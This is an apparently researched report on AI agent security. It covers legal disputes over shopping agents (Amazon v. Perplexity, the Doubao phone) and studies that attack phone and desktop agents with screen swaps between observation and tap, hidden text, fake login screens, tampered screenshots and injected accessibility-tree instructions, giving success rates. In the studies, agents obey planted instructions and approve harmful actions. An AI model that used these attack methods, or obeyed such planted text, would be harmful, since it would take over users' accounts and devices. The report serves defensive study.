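Here $p_i$ is the strength of version $i$ and $R$ is its rating. The version with the trained model scored 120 points higher than the unaided agent. This makes it $10^{120/400} \approx 2$ times as strong, so people would prefer its attempt about 67% of the time. The version with written criteria scored 75 points higher than the unaided agent, so people would prefer its attempt about 61% of the time. The advantage was clearest when the agents had only 15 steps.

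These ratings do not show how often an agent repaired the damage, because both attempts in any pair may have failed, one less badly than the other. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a mailbox would learn more from how often it fully undid the harm and how often it made things worse.

In BackBench, Li and colleagues also assume that something has already detected the harm and handed control to an agent that will try to repair it. But after deliberate misuse, the person directing the agent does not want to repair the harm, so the victim or the service has to notice it first. By then some of the harm may be permanent, since deleting a message does not help if its readers have already copied the file it shared.

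## Disputes over whose permission an agent needs, from November 2025

In the expense claim example, the employer controlled both the agent's permissions and the site. More often, users let an agent into their own accounts on a site that someone else runs, such as an online shop, and the site's owner may not want it there. US courts have considered, in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, whether the owner can call the agent's access unauthorised even though the user allowed it. In China, several large apps blocked an assistant that came with a new phone, and no court was involved.

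The people using these agents wanted to shop or answer messages, so neither dispute is strictly about misuse. But a site often can't tell a customer's agent from a thief's, and measures that block one tend to block both.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop for the user. Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to keep its shopping agents off Amazon's site about a year before suing the company. Perplexity agreed, then resumed sending them when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, which Perplexity called "bullying". On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued in a federal court in California. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert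 AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleges Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, passed in 1986, and on a similar Californian law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. It is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity accessed a computer in one of these ways, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damages. The Act does not define authorisation, so parties can dispute whose permission is needed when one owns the account and another owns the server.

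The best precedent for Amazon was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Facebook users had voluntarily shared their login details with Power Ventures. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

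Later rulings read the Act more narrowly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cites *Van Buren* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that someone allowed to see information does not exceed their authorised access by using it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access without authorisation. Neither ruling settled Amazon's case, because the Assistant also worked inside password-protected accounts.

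Judge Maxine Chesney found the question close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. She reasoned that the user's permission was not enough, writing that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. The order would have taken effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

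Perplexity argued on appeal that only Comet's users, not its own computers, had ever accessed Amazon's servers. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers actively directed the Assistant inside protected parts of the site. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one judge at the June hearing worried about the "unintended consequences" of applying such an old law to AI.

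The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, concluding that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either law. The judges noted that the user's browser, Comet, requests each page from Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for it to carry out in the browser. Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. The judges also rejected the idea that Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to gain entry. In their view, the user gains entry with the Assistant's help. They added that the Assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that means a person or a company.

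Amazon emphasised that Perplexity's servers chose the agent's actions, while the court emphasised that the user's browser carried them out. Amazon's argument has some merit, because a customer who asks for a pair of shoes does not decide on each click. But the judges also had to consider that a ruling for Amazon might expose that customer to criminal liability for helping Perplexity to break in. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused.

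Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court let it stand, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns which computers communicate with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on that point. That ruling lifted a temporary order but did not finally decide Amazon's claims.

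### What the August ruling left open

The Ninth Circuit held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, so it did not have to decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a site owner's refusal, and *Power Ventures* therefore still stands. The judges distinguished that case partly because the court in 2016 had assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures itself had accessed Facebook's servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the new ruling but noted that it was not the outright reversal of *Power Ventures* that some had hoped for.

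In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Such terms mattered later in *hiQ*. hiQ had won its argument about the CFAA, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Contracts may also expose the agent's users to legal claims. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, asks in a comment on it how the ruling affects Perplexity's customers. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon might have claims against them, although it would be odd for the company to sue its own customers.

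The ruling also depends on Comet's design. OpenAI's Operator, by contrast, ran in a remote browser, so OpenAI's computers contacted websites directly, and a court could treat that as access by OpenAI. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. This is in tension with the security advice to run agents on a separate computer. Following that security advice may leave the developer more exposed to liability under the CFAA.

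The ruling does little to protect a criminal who sends an agent into someone else's account. If the person directing the agent is the one who accesses the site, the criminal is accessing it without permission from either the customer or the shop. The ruling mainly makes it harder to hold the agent's supplier responsible under the CFAA, and the judges left open other grounds, including tort claims (civil claims for harm).

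Goldman recalls an earlier case in which a supplier did lose. In 2007 Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts remain murky, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG relayed their requests through many of its own network addresses to make them harder to block. Goldman suggests that a supplier may become responsible once it helps its users enough, though nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

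### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 a similar dispute arose in China over an agent with access to the whole phone. ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant could move between apps to place orders, manage bookings and reply to messages at a spoken command. It came with the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that went on sale to developers and industry professionals on 1 December for 3,499 yuan (about $495).

The phone gave the assistant an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program simulate taps in other apps. Phone makers usually reserve it for their own system components. *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* (Lv, Li and Zheng) cites technicians who said the assistant could also read the screen and was in effect part of the operating system. An agent with this permission can tap without an accessibility service, so rules on accessibility services,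 such as Google Play's, would not be enough to control it.

Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out when the assistant tried to operate it. They saw a message about an "abnormality in the login environment". In their apps, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to turn off the assistant before continuing. Longport's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest*, an article on an investors' site, reports that the shopping app Taobao and various bank apps also stopped the assistant at login or payment.

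WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security checks. This is plausible, because banking trojans use simulated taps and payment apps have good reason to look for them. But Tencent and ByteDance are also competitors, and WeChat's short statement is consistent with either a security motive or a competitive one.

Doubao's team denied that the assistant was hacking anything and said users had to authorise it before it could operate the phone. The team also said it would not make payments, verify users' identities for them, or store screen content in the cloud for training. These limits addressed some of the concerns about theft, but app companies still had no say in whether the assistant could use their apps, and no obvious way to check that it kept to the limits. Doubao said it had no plans to make its own phone and was negotiating with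 several manufacturers to put the assistant on theirs, so app companies could expect to encounter it on other phones.

### Chinese standards for agents

Chinese standards bodies had begun to address such agents before the phone went on sale. The China Software Industry Association published *Security Requirements for Accessibility of Mobile Internet Services* (2025) in April 2025 and *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025) in October. Both are association standards, which companies adopt voluntarily.

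On the day of the phone's launch, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee released guidelines on agents' interactions with apps. According to Lv and colleagues, the guidelines prohibit an agent from bypassing a third-party app's verification measures by simulating the user's behaviour. A face scan or one-time code is supposed to show that the customer is present, which it can't do if an agent can complete the step alone. The guidelines came too early to be a response to the dispute, but they address part of it.

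Lv and colleagues report that "dual authorisation", which would require both the user and the app's owner to agree, was still some way off. It would give app owners the say that Amazon wants in the United States, and would also apply to agents whose tasks involve no verification step, such as one that only compares prices.

### Security concerns and commercial motives

On 20 September 2026, the day before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin reports that, according to Amazon, Meta never told it Muse would use the store, and the agent does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also alleges that Muse scrapes account data.

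Storing login details is a security concern because a company that holds many customers' passwords is an attractive target for attackers. Meta's launch announcement says that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that whatever users share goes into secure storage. Amazon's suspicion that the details are stored and Meta's statement could both be true if the model that chooses the clicks never sees what is in storage. To assess the risk, an outsider would need to know who can open that storage and what the agent can do once it has logged in.

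Amazon also has reason to be cautious about agents in customers' accounts, since Gray Swan's tests showed that attackers can still sometimes hijack even a strong model. A hijacked shopping agent might order the wrong goods or reveal an address. But the risk applies to any agent that reads text from strangers, including one that Amazon approves or builds itself.

Other objections are more commercial. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalisation in its shopping pages, so people see products chosen without regard to their history. According to FindLaw, Amazon warned of a "degraded shopping experience" in the Perplexity case, while Perplexity argued that Amazon was more concerned about shoppers seeing fewer advertisements. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote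 its own AI tools. Customers can judge whether shopping through an agent is worse, and stop if it is. They are much less able to judge how safely a company stores their passwords, so the security argument is the better reason for a shop to intervene.

Amazon had also blocked crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers adapt to shopping agents, told Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be "the front door", not just "the back end of the internet".

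Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, similarly described the Doubao dispute as a struggle between phone makers, model developers and app developers over access to private data. Some app owners also have their own agents. Alibaba, for example, owns Taobao and develops the Qwen assistant. According to Ma, in *“端侧智能体”将走向何方* ("Where are on-device agents heading?"), Qwen ran a promotion in February 2026 in which people could ask it to order milk tea, and demand at one point crashed its servers. A company that owns both a shopping app and an agent has a reason to keep out rival agents even if they are safe.

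### Is the user's permission enough?

Those who think the user's permission is enough argue that the agent does only what its user could do by hand. People choose their own browsers, password managers and screen readers without asking each website. If a shop could forbid any software that clicks on a customer's behalf, it could forbid software that a disabled customer needs. The digital rights group EFF says that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) in support of Perplexity.

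This argument is most convincing for a customer's own orders and weaker for a messaging app, where much of what the agent reads comes from other people. A WeChat user can agree to send their own messages to ByteDance's servers, but the friends who wrote to them have not agreed to this. The user also can't guarantee that the agent will do only what they asked.

### The case for the service's consent

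When an agent goes wrong, the service may have to deal with the results, such as disputed payments and stolen accounts. The service also sees patterns across many accounts that no single customer can see. Goldman accepts that server owners need legal power to fend off hostile attacks, and asks why the law should not support Amazon when Amazon has made its wishes so clear. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

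Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app offers the restaurant's food to its own customers, whereas Comet's Assistant uses the customer's existing Amazon account. The Assistant is closer to a personal assistant who shops for someone else. Shops can turn personal assistants away too, but they rarely have a reason to.

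Goldman worries mainly that under a consent rule, site owners will claim more power than they need. If every site could set its own terms for agents and enforce them in court, ordinary people might break a contract without knowing it, since few customers read such terms. Old terms can also be hard to apply to agents. For example, Amazon's terms prohibited "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", which fits a program that copies prices better than it fits one that buys shoes.

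### Identification

Agents could also be required to identify themselves, whether or not sites may refuse them. Browsers already send each site a user-agent string, a short text naming the software making the request. Ropes & Gray report that Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant. If agents identified themselves this way, a shop could ask the customer to confirm an agent's purchases, or count how often agents repeat an action such as posting a review. It could also investigate an agent's error without attributing it to the customer.

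Malware can omit a label of this kind or copy one from an ordinary browser, so labels alone will not catch it. They could still make malware easier to find, because if honest agents identified themselves, a site would have more reason to suspect unlabelled automated clicks. On a phone, the operating system might have to supply the label, since an app cannot determine from a simulated tap which program made it.

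Perplexity's reluctance is understandable, because Amazon wanted the label so it could block the Assistant. If a site may refuse any agent it recognises, requiring agents to identify themselves is much like requiring the site's consent, and it penalises the agents that comply. Developers would have less reason to hide their agents if sites could refuse them only on stated grounds, such as a documented security risk. But someone other than the site's owner would then have to judge whether those grounds were genuine.

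## Phone agents misled by other apps, January to August 2026

An agent with as much access as ByteDance's Doubao assistant is also useful to an app with very little access. If an app without permission to send text messages can influence what the agent sees or where its taps land, the agent may act as a confused deputy and send the messages for it.

Apps can mislead an agent because they share one screen. An app can open another app, post notifications and, with the user's permission, draw overlays. Many apps also display text from strangers, such as reviews and messages. The agent receives all of this as a single screenshot or accessibility tree and tends to treat it as a true account of what is happening on the phone.

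People also trust their screens, as the participants in *Cloak and Dagger* did, but they look continuously and would normally notice if a shopping app replaced a notes app. An agent looks once, spends several seconds choosing an action, and often taps without looking again. It can also read text that a person can't see. Between January and August 2026, four studies examined how attackers could exploit these differences, three on phones and one on computers.

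### The interval between looking and tapping

Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Permission Manipulation*, point out that agents assume the screen stays the same while they think:

$$S(T_o) = S(T_a)$$

Android doesn't guarantee that the screen will stay the same between the moment an agent observes it and the moment the agent acts. If a call comes in just before the agent presses "Send", the tap may answer the phone instead.

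An app can cause the same error on purpose by opening another app during the interval. For example, an agent might see a "Save" button at (940, 1560) in a notes app. If a shopping app with a "Buy" button at that point opens before the agent taps, the agent buys something. The agent reasoned correctly about the screen it saw, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions or strange reasoning will find nothing wrong.

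Qian and colleagues tested six open-source Android agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, Mobile-Use, AppAgent, MobiAgent and Zhipu's AutoGLM. The average interval ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. They assumed the attacker controls an ordinary-looking app that the user has installed and asks the agent to use. The app has none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, but the attacker has already studied the target apps and the agent's speed on a similar phone.

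The 15 tasks included sending a text message, installing an app, deleting files and buying something online. The attack succeeded on all 15 with Mobile-Agent-v3 and Droidrun, and on ten with AppAgent, the most resistant. It succeeded in 80 of the 88 combinations of agent and task that the agents supported. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. Longer attacks exploited the fact that an agent in the wrong app usually tried to return to the original one, which could then redirect another tap.

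Confirmation dialogs gave some protection until the attacking app supplied a plausible reason for the request in advance. The agents approved 1 of 60 requests to delete files when the app gave no such reason and 34 of 60 when it did. Banking trojans have to trick the phone's owner into granting them accessibility permission, but the agents often turned on an accessibility service for the attacking app once it had opened the right settings page, apparently because they took this to be part of the task.

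When the researchers restricted an agent to certain apps, repeated redirection became more reliable, because the agent treated the unexpected app as an error and went straight back to the attacking one. The restriction seems to have depended on the agent obeying it. An operating system that refused taps outside the permitted apps would have stopped the purchase.

None of the 67 antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the attacking app. The app contained no malicious code, because the agent and the target app carried out the harmful actions.

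Qian and colleagues call for defences but propose none. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested one on desktop computers, where the interval between capturing the screen and clicking averaged 6.5 seconds over ten tasks. A separate program checks the screen again just before each click and cancels the click if something has changed. The check took less than a tenth of a second and stopped all 180 attempts that used overlays or rearranged windows. That figure overstates its effect, because only 75 of 180 attempts redirected the click in matching trials without the check.

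The check stopped only one of 45 attempts that left no visible trace, and it did so by accident. In such an attempt, a web page's button might look the same but send an order to a different address. The attacker in Xu's study could already run programs in the user's desktop session, a stronger position than the phone app had in the January study.

The check raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent. On a phone, where videos, advertisements and incoming messages keep changing the screen, the check would probably have to tolerate more change or interrupt the agent more often. Faster models will shorten the interval between screenshot and action, but an agent that plans several actions from one screenshot lengthens it for the later actions.

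### Clicking on the wrong thing

A click can also go wrong if the model misjudges a button's position or somebody alters the screenshot before the model receives it. Liu and colleagues, who built the click checker described earlier, group these two problems with the interval under the name "visual confused deputy". In all three, the model approves one action and the agent performs another.

A demonstration in March used a mock-up of a security team's control panel. Compromised agent software altered the screenshot so that a routine button appeared where a restricted one was. Clicking there opened the dialog for resetting an administrator's credentials. A script, not a language model, clicked where a deceived model would be expected to click, so the demonstration confirms where the click would land but not how often an agent would be deceived.

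The assumed attacker is much more powerful than a malicious phone app, because the compromised software both takes the screenshots and carries out the clicks. It could press the restricted button without consulting the model. Altering the screenshot mainly helps the attacker avoid blame, since the agent's log would appear to record an ordinary misclick.

The click checker, the proposed remedy, blocked all five clicks on the restricted button in the mock-up and allowed all three ordinary clicks. In 13 situations recreated from OS-Harm, it blocked all seven harmful clicks but also two of the six harmless ones. The researchers say it detected a mismatch between intention and target in only one of the seven harmful cases. In the other six, it reacted to a button that looked dangerous in itself.

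To detect an altered screenshot, the checker needs a picture taken directly from the display, because compromised software could give the checker the same altered screenshot it gave the model. Misjudged positions should become less common as models improve, but even a better model cannot detect that its screenshot is false.

### Hidden content and unprotected channels

Many phone agents from independent developers run on a computer and control the phone through the Android Debug Bridge. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, published in July 2026, Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested five of them: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. They devised seven attacks, assuming that the user had installed a malicious app, and ran each attack 20 times on each agent. One attack needed no permission, while the other six needed permission to draw overlays, use shared storage or run an accessibility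 service.

Some of the attacks used text that agents can read in a screenshot but users don't see, either because it is too faint to notice or because the phone's rounded corners or camera cut-out hide it. Six language models read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness, and all five agents read the text in the hidden areas.

These results show that models can read hidden text, but not that they will obey it. The phrase in the faint-text test wasn't an instruction. The researchers relied on earlier research into human vision instead of testing whether people could see the text.

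In a more complete test, the researchers asked each agent to log in to WeChat, and the malicious app covered WeChat with a fake login screen. Every agent entered the credentials into the fake screen in all 20 trials. Logging in was the assigned task, so the agents had less reason for suspicion than a person might have on seeing an unexpected login screen.

The remaining attacks concerned the channels through which the agents receive screenshots and send commands. One used an accessibility service to record what the agent typed, which works just as well on a human user. The others exploited flaws that depended on how each agent was built:

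| Flaw | Agents affected | How the other agents avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Another app could alter a saved screenshot before the agent collected it | 4 of 5 | MobA sent screenshots straight to the computer |
| Another app could receive the text that the agent was typing | 3 of 5 | AppAgent and AppAgentX used a different input method |
| The computer could run text from the model as a command | 4 of 5 | Open-AutoGLM encoded the text first |

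In the most serious demonstration, a malicious app on the phone combined several weaknesses to run a harmless command on the computer controlling AppAgent. An attacker could use the same access to install malware there.

Each flaw in the table was absent from at least one of the five agents, so developers know how to fix them. Zhang and colleagues recommend much the same fixes: sending screenshots directly, restricting which apps can receive typed text, and never letting the computer interpret that text as a command.

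The problems with what agents see affected all five agents and are harder to fix. Raising the contrast of screenshots may expose faint text, but the researchers expect this to give only partial protection. An agent can mask hidden areas of the screen, though the researchers call this a workaround. It can also check which app is in front before and after each action to catch a fake login screen. The study did not test any of these remedies.

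Zhang and colleagues also warn against relying on confirmation requests. An agent usually asks for confirmation when its model classifies an action as sensitive, but a manipulated screen can make a sensitive action look routine. They recommend basing the request on what the action would do, which requires information from a source other than the screen.

### Instructions in the accessibility tree

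In August, Deivasigamani and colleagues tested whether phone agents obey hidden text. They used MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two agent frameworks that rely mainly on the accessibility tree, and ran each with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

The assumed attacker can change some of the text that the agent reads, but not the user's request or the agent itself. The researchers tried nine ways of delivering such text. Some required an app on the phone, but a web page only required the agent to visit it. For eight of the nine, the text was an instruction to look up the phone's build number, which identifies its version of Android, and include it in the answer. This task is harmless and unrelated to the user's request.

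The researchers ran 420 trials, with five for each combination of settings. They recorded whether the agent adopted the instruction in its reasoning, whether it took any step that the user hadn't requested, and whether it finished the attacker's task:

| Framework and model | Adopted the instruction | Took an unrequested step | Finished the attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
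| MobileRun, Qwen | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

Deivasigamani and colleagues conclude that Mobile-Use appears more robust overall than MobileRun, but the comparison is uneven. MobileRun's figures include a ninth attack, with no equivalent for Mobile-Use, in which someone tampers with a stored guide that MobileRun consults when planning. This attack succeeded in all 20 trials. MobileRun's figures also cover versions that received no screenshots, whereas Mobile-Use always received them.

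The fairest comparison uses the eight shared attacks and the version of MobileRun with a planner and screenshots. With Gemma, MobileRun finished the attacker's task in 57.5% of trials and Mobile-Use in 75%. With Qwen, the rates were 45% for MobileRun and 15% for Mobile-Use. Each rate comes from only 40 trials, but the results suggest that which framework is safer depends on the model.

Planted instructions worked best when they were part of something the user had asked the agent to read. In MobileRun, a false item in a shopping list succeeded in 90% of trials with either Gemma or Qwen. An overlay from an unrelated app succeeded in 50% of trials with Gemma and 5% with Qwen. Telling an agent to ignore interruptions would therefore not address the more successful attack.

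The proposed defences start with recording where each piece of text came from, so that the agent could summarise a stranger's text without letting it change the plan. Before moving to another app, the agent would check that the user's request called for it. Opening the phone's settings to summarise a shopping list would fail this check. The check would be harder to apply to a request such as "organise my trip", which could reasonably involve a dozen apps. These proposals are also untested.

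Claude Fable 5.1 resisted injected instructions much better in Gray Swan's tests, although those tests used different attacks. This resistance wouldn't help if an attack changed the screen after the agent looked at it but before it tapped, because that attack works even when the model has read the original screen correctly.

### Screenshots compared with the accessibility tree

Some weaknesses belong to one way of observing the screen, and an agent could in principle detect them by checking it against the other:

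| Weakness | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Would comparing them help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen changes before the tap | Affected | Affected if the agent taps by position | Only if the agent looks again before tapping |
| Visible text from a stranger contains an instruction | Affected | Affected | No, because both contain it |
| Text is in the tree but not on the screen | Not affected | Affected | Yes |
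| Text is on the screen but people can't see it | Affected | Affected if the tree includes the text | Sometimes |
| Somebody alters the screenshot | Affected | Not affected | Yes |
| The model misjudges a button's position | Affected | Mostly avoids the problem | Yes |

The accessibility tree did not protect agents from changes during the interval. Droidrun finds buttons in the tree but taps their coordinates, and the January attack succeeded on all 15 tasks. An agent that asked Android to press a particular element would be less likely to press a button in another app by mistake, but Qian and colleagues did not test that separately.

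Agents that see only screenshots can also fall for injected instructions. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes an agent that was looking for reviews of a product's battery life when a visible review told it to add the product to the shopping cart. Such attacks on screenshot-only agents succeeded more than 19% of the time in every setting tested.

*When Agents See Differently* (2026) notes that instructions placed only in the accessibility tree cannot affect agents that work only from screenshots, although low-contrast text still can. An agent that reads the tree can also select controls that are too small or transparent for a person to use.

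Many agents receive both a screenshot and the tree, but they don't necessarily compare them. Deivasigamani and colleagues tested MobileRun with and without screenshots. For the eight attacks that they ran on every version, these are the numbers of successful attacks out of 40:

| Model and type of agent | Tree only | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, acting directly | 34 | 36 |
| Gemma, with a planner | 35 | 23 |
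| Qwen, acting directly | 22 | 17 |
| Qwen, with a planner | 21 | 18 |

Adding a screenshot reduced successful attacks from 112 to 94 out of 160, and two-thirds of that fall came from Gemma with a planner. A screenshot should help most when an instruction is in the accessibility tree but not on the screen, because the agent can see the mismatch. In that test, the agents didn't use this evidence that something was wrong, and the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials both with and without a screenshot.

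*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reported a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with a screenshot added, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A separate program could do the comparison and stop the agent if the two disagreed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes such a check for web pages, in which a second model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying structure. This can reveal, for example, that an apparent button is part of an advertisement. But whoever controls the advertisement can also rewrite that part of the structure to match the false appearance. The paper also suggests giving the screenshot to a model from a different company, since an attack designed to fool one model is less likely to also fool another.

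These comparisons can also produce false alarms. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) reports that the tree on desktop computers omits some visible content, because developers have marked that content as hidden from assistive software. A checker that treated every difference as an attack would stop on many harmless pages. The tree for a single screen can also be as long as 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), so sending all of it to a second model would be slow and expensive.

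Xu estimates that a check using a second call to a language model would add about five seconds to each action, roughly as long as the interval that attackers already exploit. The screen might change during the check, so the agent would still need to look at it again quickly just before clicking.

### Disclosure and attacks outside research

Zhang and colleagues tried to notify developers before submitting their paper, but had trouble finding anyone responsible. They contacted companies including Tencent and Alibaba, whose security teams mainly handle their own products rather than open-source research projects. The projects' GitHub pages had no private channel for reporting security flaws. The researchers sent detailed reports to public contacts and outside reporting services, and allowed 90 days for a response where they could. They report no fixes, and warn that some flaws may remain if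 maintainers don't respond or have abandoned the projects.

Neither Qian and colleagues nor Deivasigamani and colleagues mention notifying developers. Liu and colleagues attacked their own mock-up, so they had no product developer to notify. Zhang and colleagues withheld working attack code, and their published demonstrations would need substantial extra work to be used for harm.

All four studies used the researchers' own devices or test environments, and none reports an attack on a real user. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks have happened, because a redirected tap can look like an agent's ordinary mistake, and antivirus software in the January study did not recognise the app that caused it. But criminals may also have had little reason to try. The agents in the phone studies were open-source projects that mostly need a connected computer and a phone with debugging turned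 on, whereas a banking trojan can work on almost any Android phone.

Assistants that come with the phone could give attackers many more targets, but none of the phone studies tested one. These assistants can use the operating system's own functions instead of the debugging bridge, which may remove some of the unprotected channels that Zhang and colleagues found. They still have to read text from strangers, and the screen may change before they tap unless something checks it again each time.

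## Malware that asks a language model where to tap, 2026

Criminals can benefit from models that read screens without hijacking anyone's assistant. In 2026 security companies found several Android trojans whose developers had used AI directly, but only some of the trojans used it to choose where to tap.

### Clicking on advertisements

Advertisers often pay for each click, so a program that clicks on advertisements automatically can make money. In January 2026 the Russian antivirus company Doctor Web described a family of trojans that did this. According to its announcement, *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps*, the malware opened web pages in a hidden browser, took screenshots of certain advertisements and used a machine-learning model to find the parts to tap. (The announcement is dated 2025, apparently by mistake.) Older click-fraud programs follow a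 script, which can fail when an advertisement changes. Paganini (2026), in *Machine learning–powered Android Trojans bypass script-based Ad Click detection*, writes that visual detection copes better with such changes.

The model could recognise images but could not plan a task. It did not need to plan, because the trojan clicked only inside its own hidden browser. Other programs in the family still used fixed scripts. The operators could also watch the hidden browser by live video and control it themselves.

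Doctor Web found the malware in six games in GetApps, phone maker Xiaomi's app store. Together, the games had more than 155,000 downloads. They were harmless until updates added the trojan, so the total may include people who deleted the game before the update. Criminals also hid the malware in modified versions of Spotify and other streaming apps. On one site that offers such versions, 16 of the 20 apps the editors recommended contained it.

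### PromptSpy

In February 2026 ESET reported PromptSpy, the first Android malware known to use generative AI to operate a phone's interface. It used Google's Gemini only to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps, so that neither the user nor Android could easily close it. The steps for doing this differ between manufacturers, so a script that works on one phone may fail on another.

PromptSpy sent Gemini the contents of the accessibility tree, carried out the action that Gemini returned, and repeated this until Gemini reported success. An ordinary GUI agent runs the same loop, but PromptSpy used it for only one minor task. In the notation used earlier, the goal $g$ never changed, the observation $o_t$ was the tree, and the memory $m_t$ held the previous exchanges.

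The rest of the malware worked without Gemini. Once the victim had turned on its accessibility service, a criminal could watch the screen and control the phone remotely. The malware could also capture the screen-lock PIN and cover the buttons for removing the malware with invisible overlays. A victim could still remove it by restarting the phone in safe mode, which disables apps that did not come with the phone.

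ESET argues that generative AI lets malware adapt to almost any phone and so could greatly increase the number of potential victims. That is true of the one function that used Gemini, but Gemini added little to the main part of the attack because a person controlling a phone remotely can already adapt to an unfamiliar layout.

PromptSpy may have had no victims. ESET had not seen it in telemetry from devices that run its software, and said it might be a proof of concept. It knew of four installer samples, which somebody in Argentina had uploaded to VirusTotal. But ESET found traces of a website that had distributed the installer and of another that probably imitated Chase Bank, so it could not rule out real attacks. SecurityWeek compared PromptSpy with PromptLock, AI-driven ransomware that ESET reported in August 2025 and that may also have been a proof of concept.

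### Two accounts of RatHat

The evidence of criminal use is much better for RatHat, a banking trojan that the security company Zimperium described on 16 September 2026. RatHat steals bank logins, one-time codes and screen-lock PINs, and gives its operators remote control of the phone. Victims install it after following links in text messages or advertisements.

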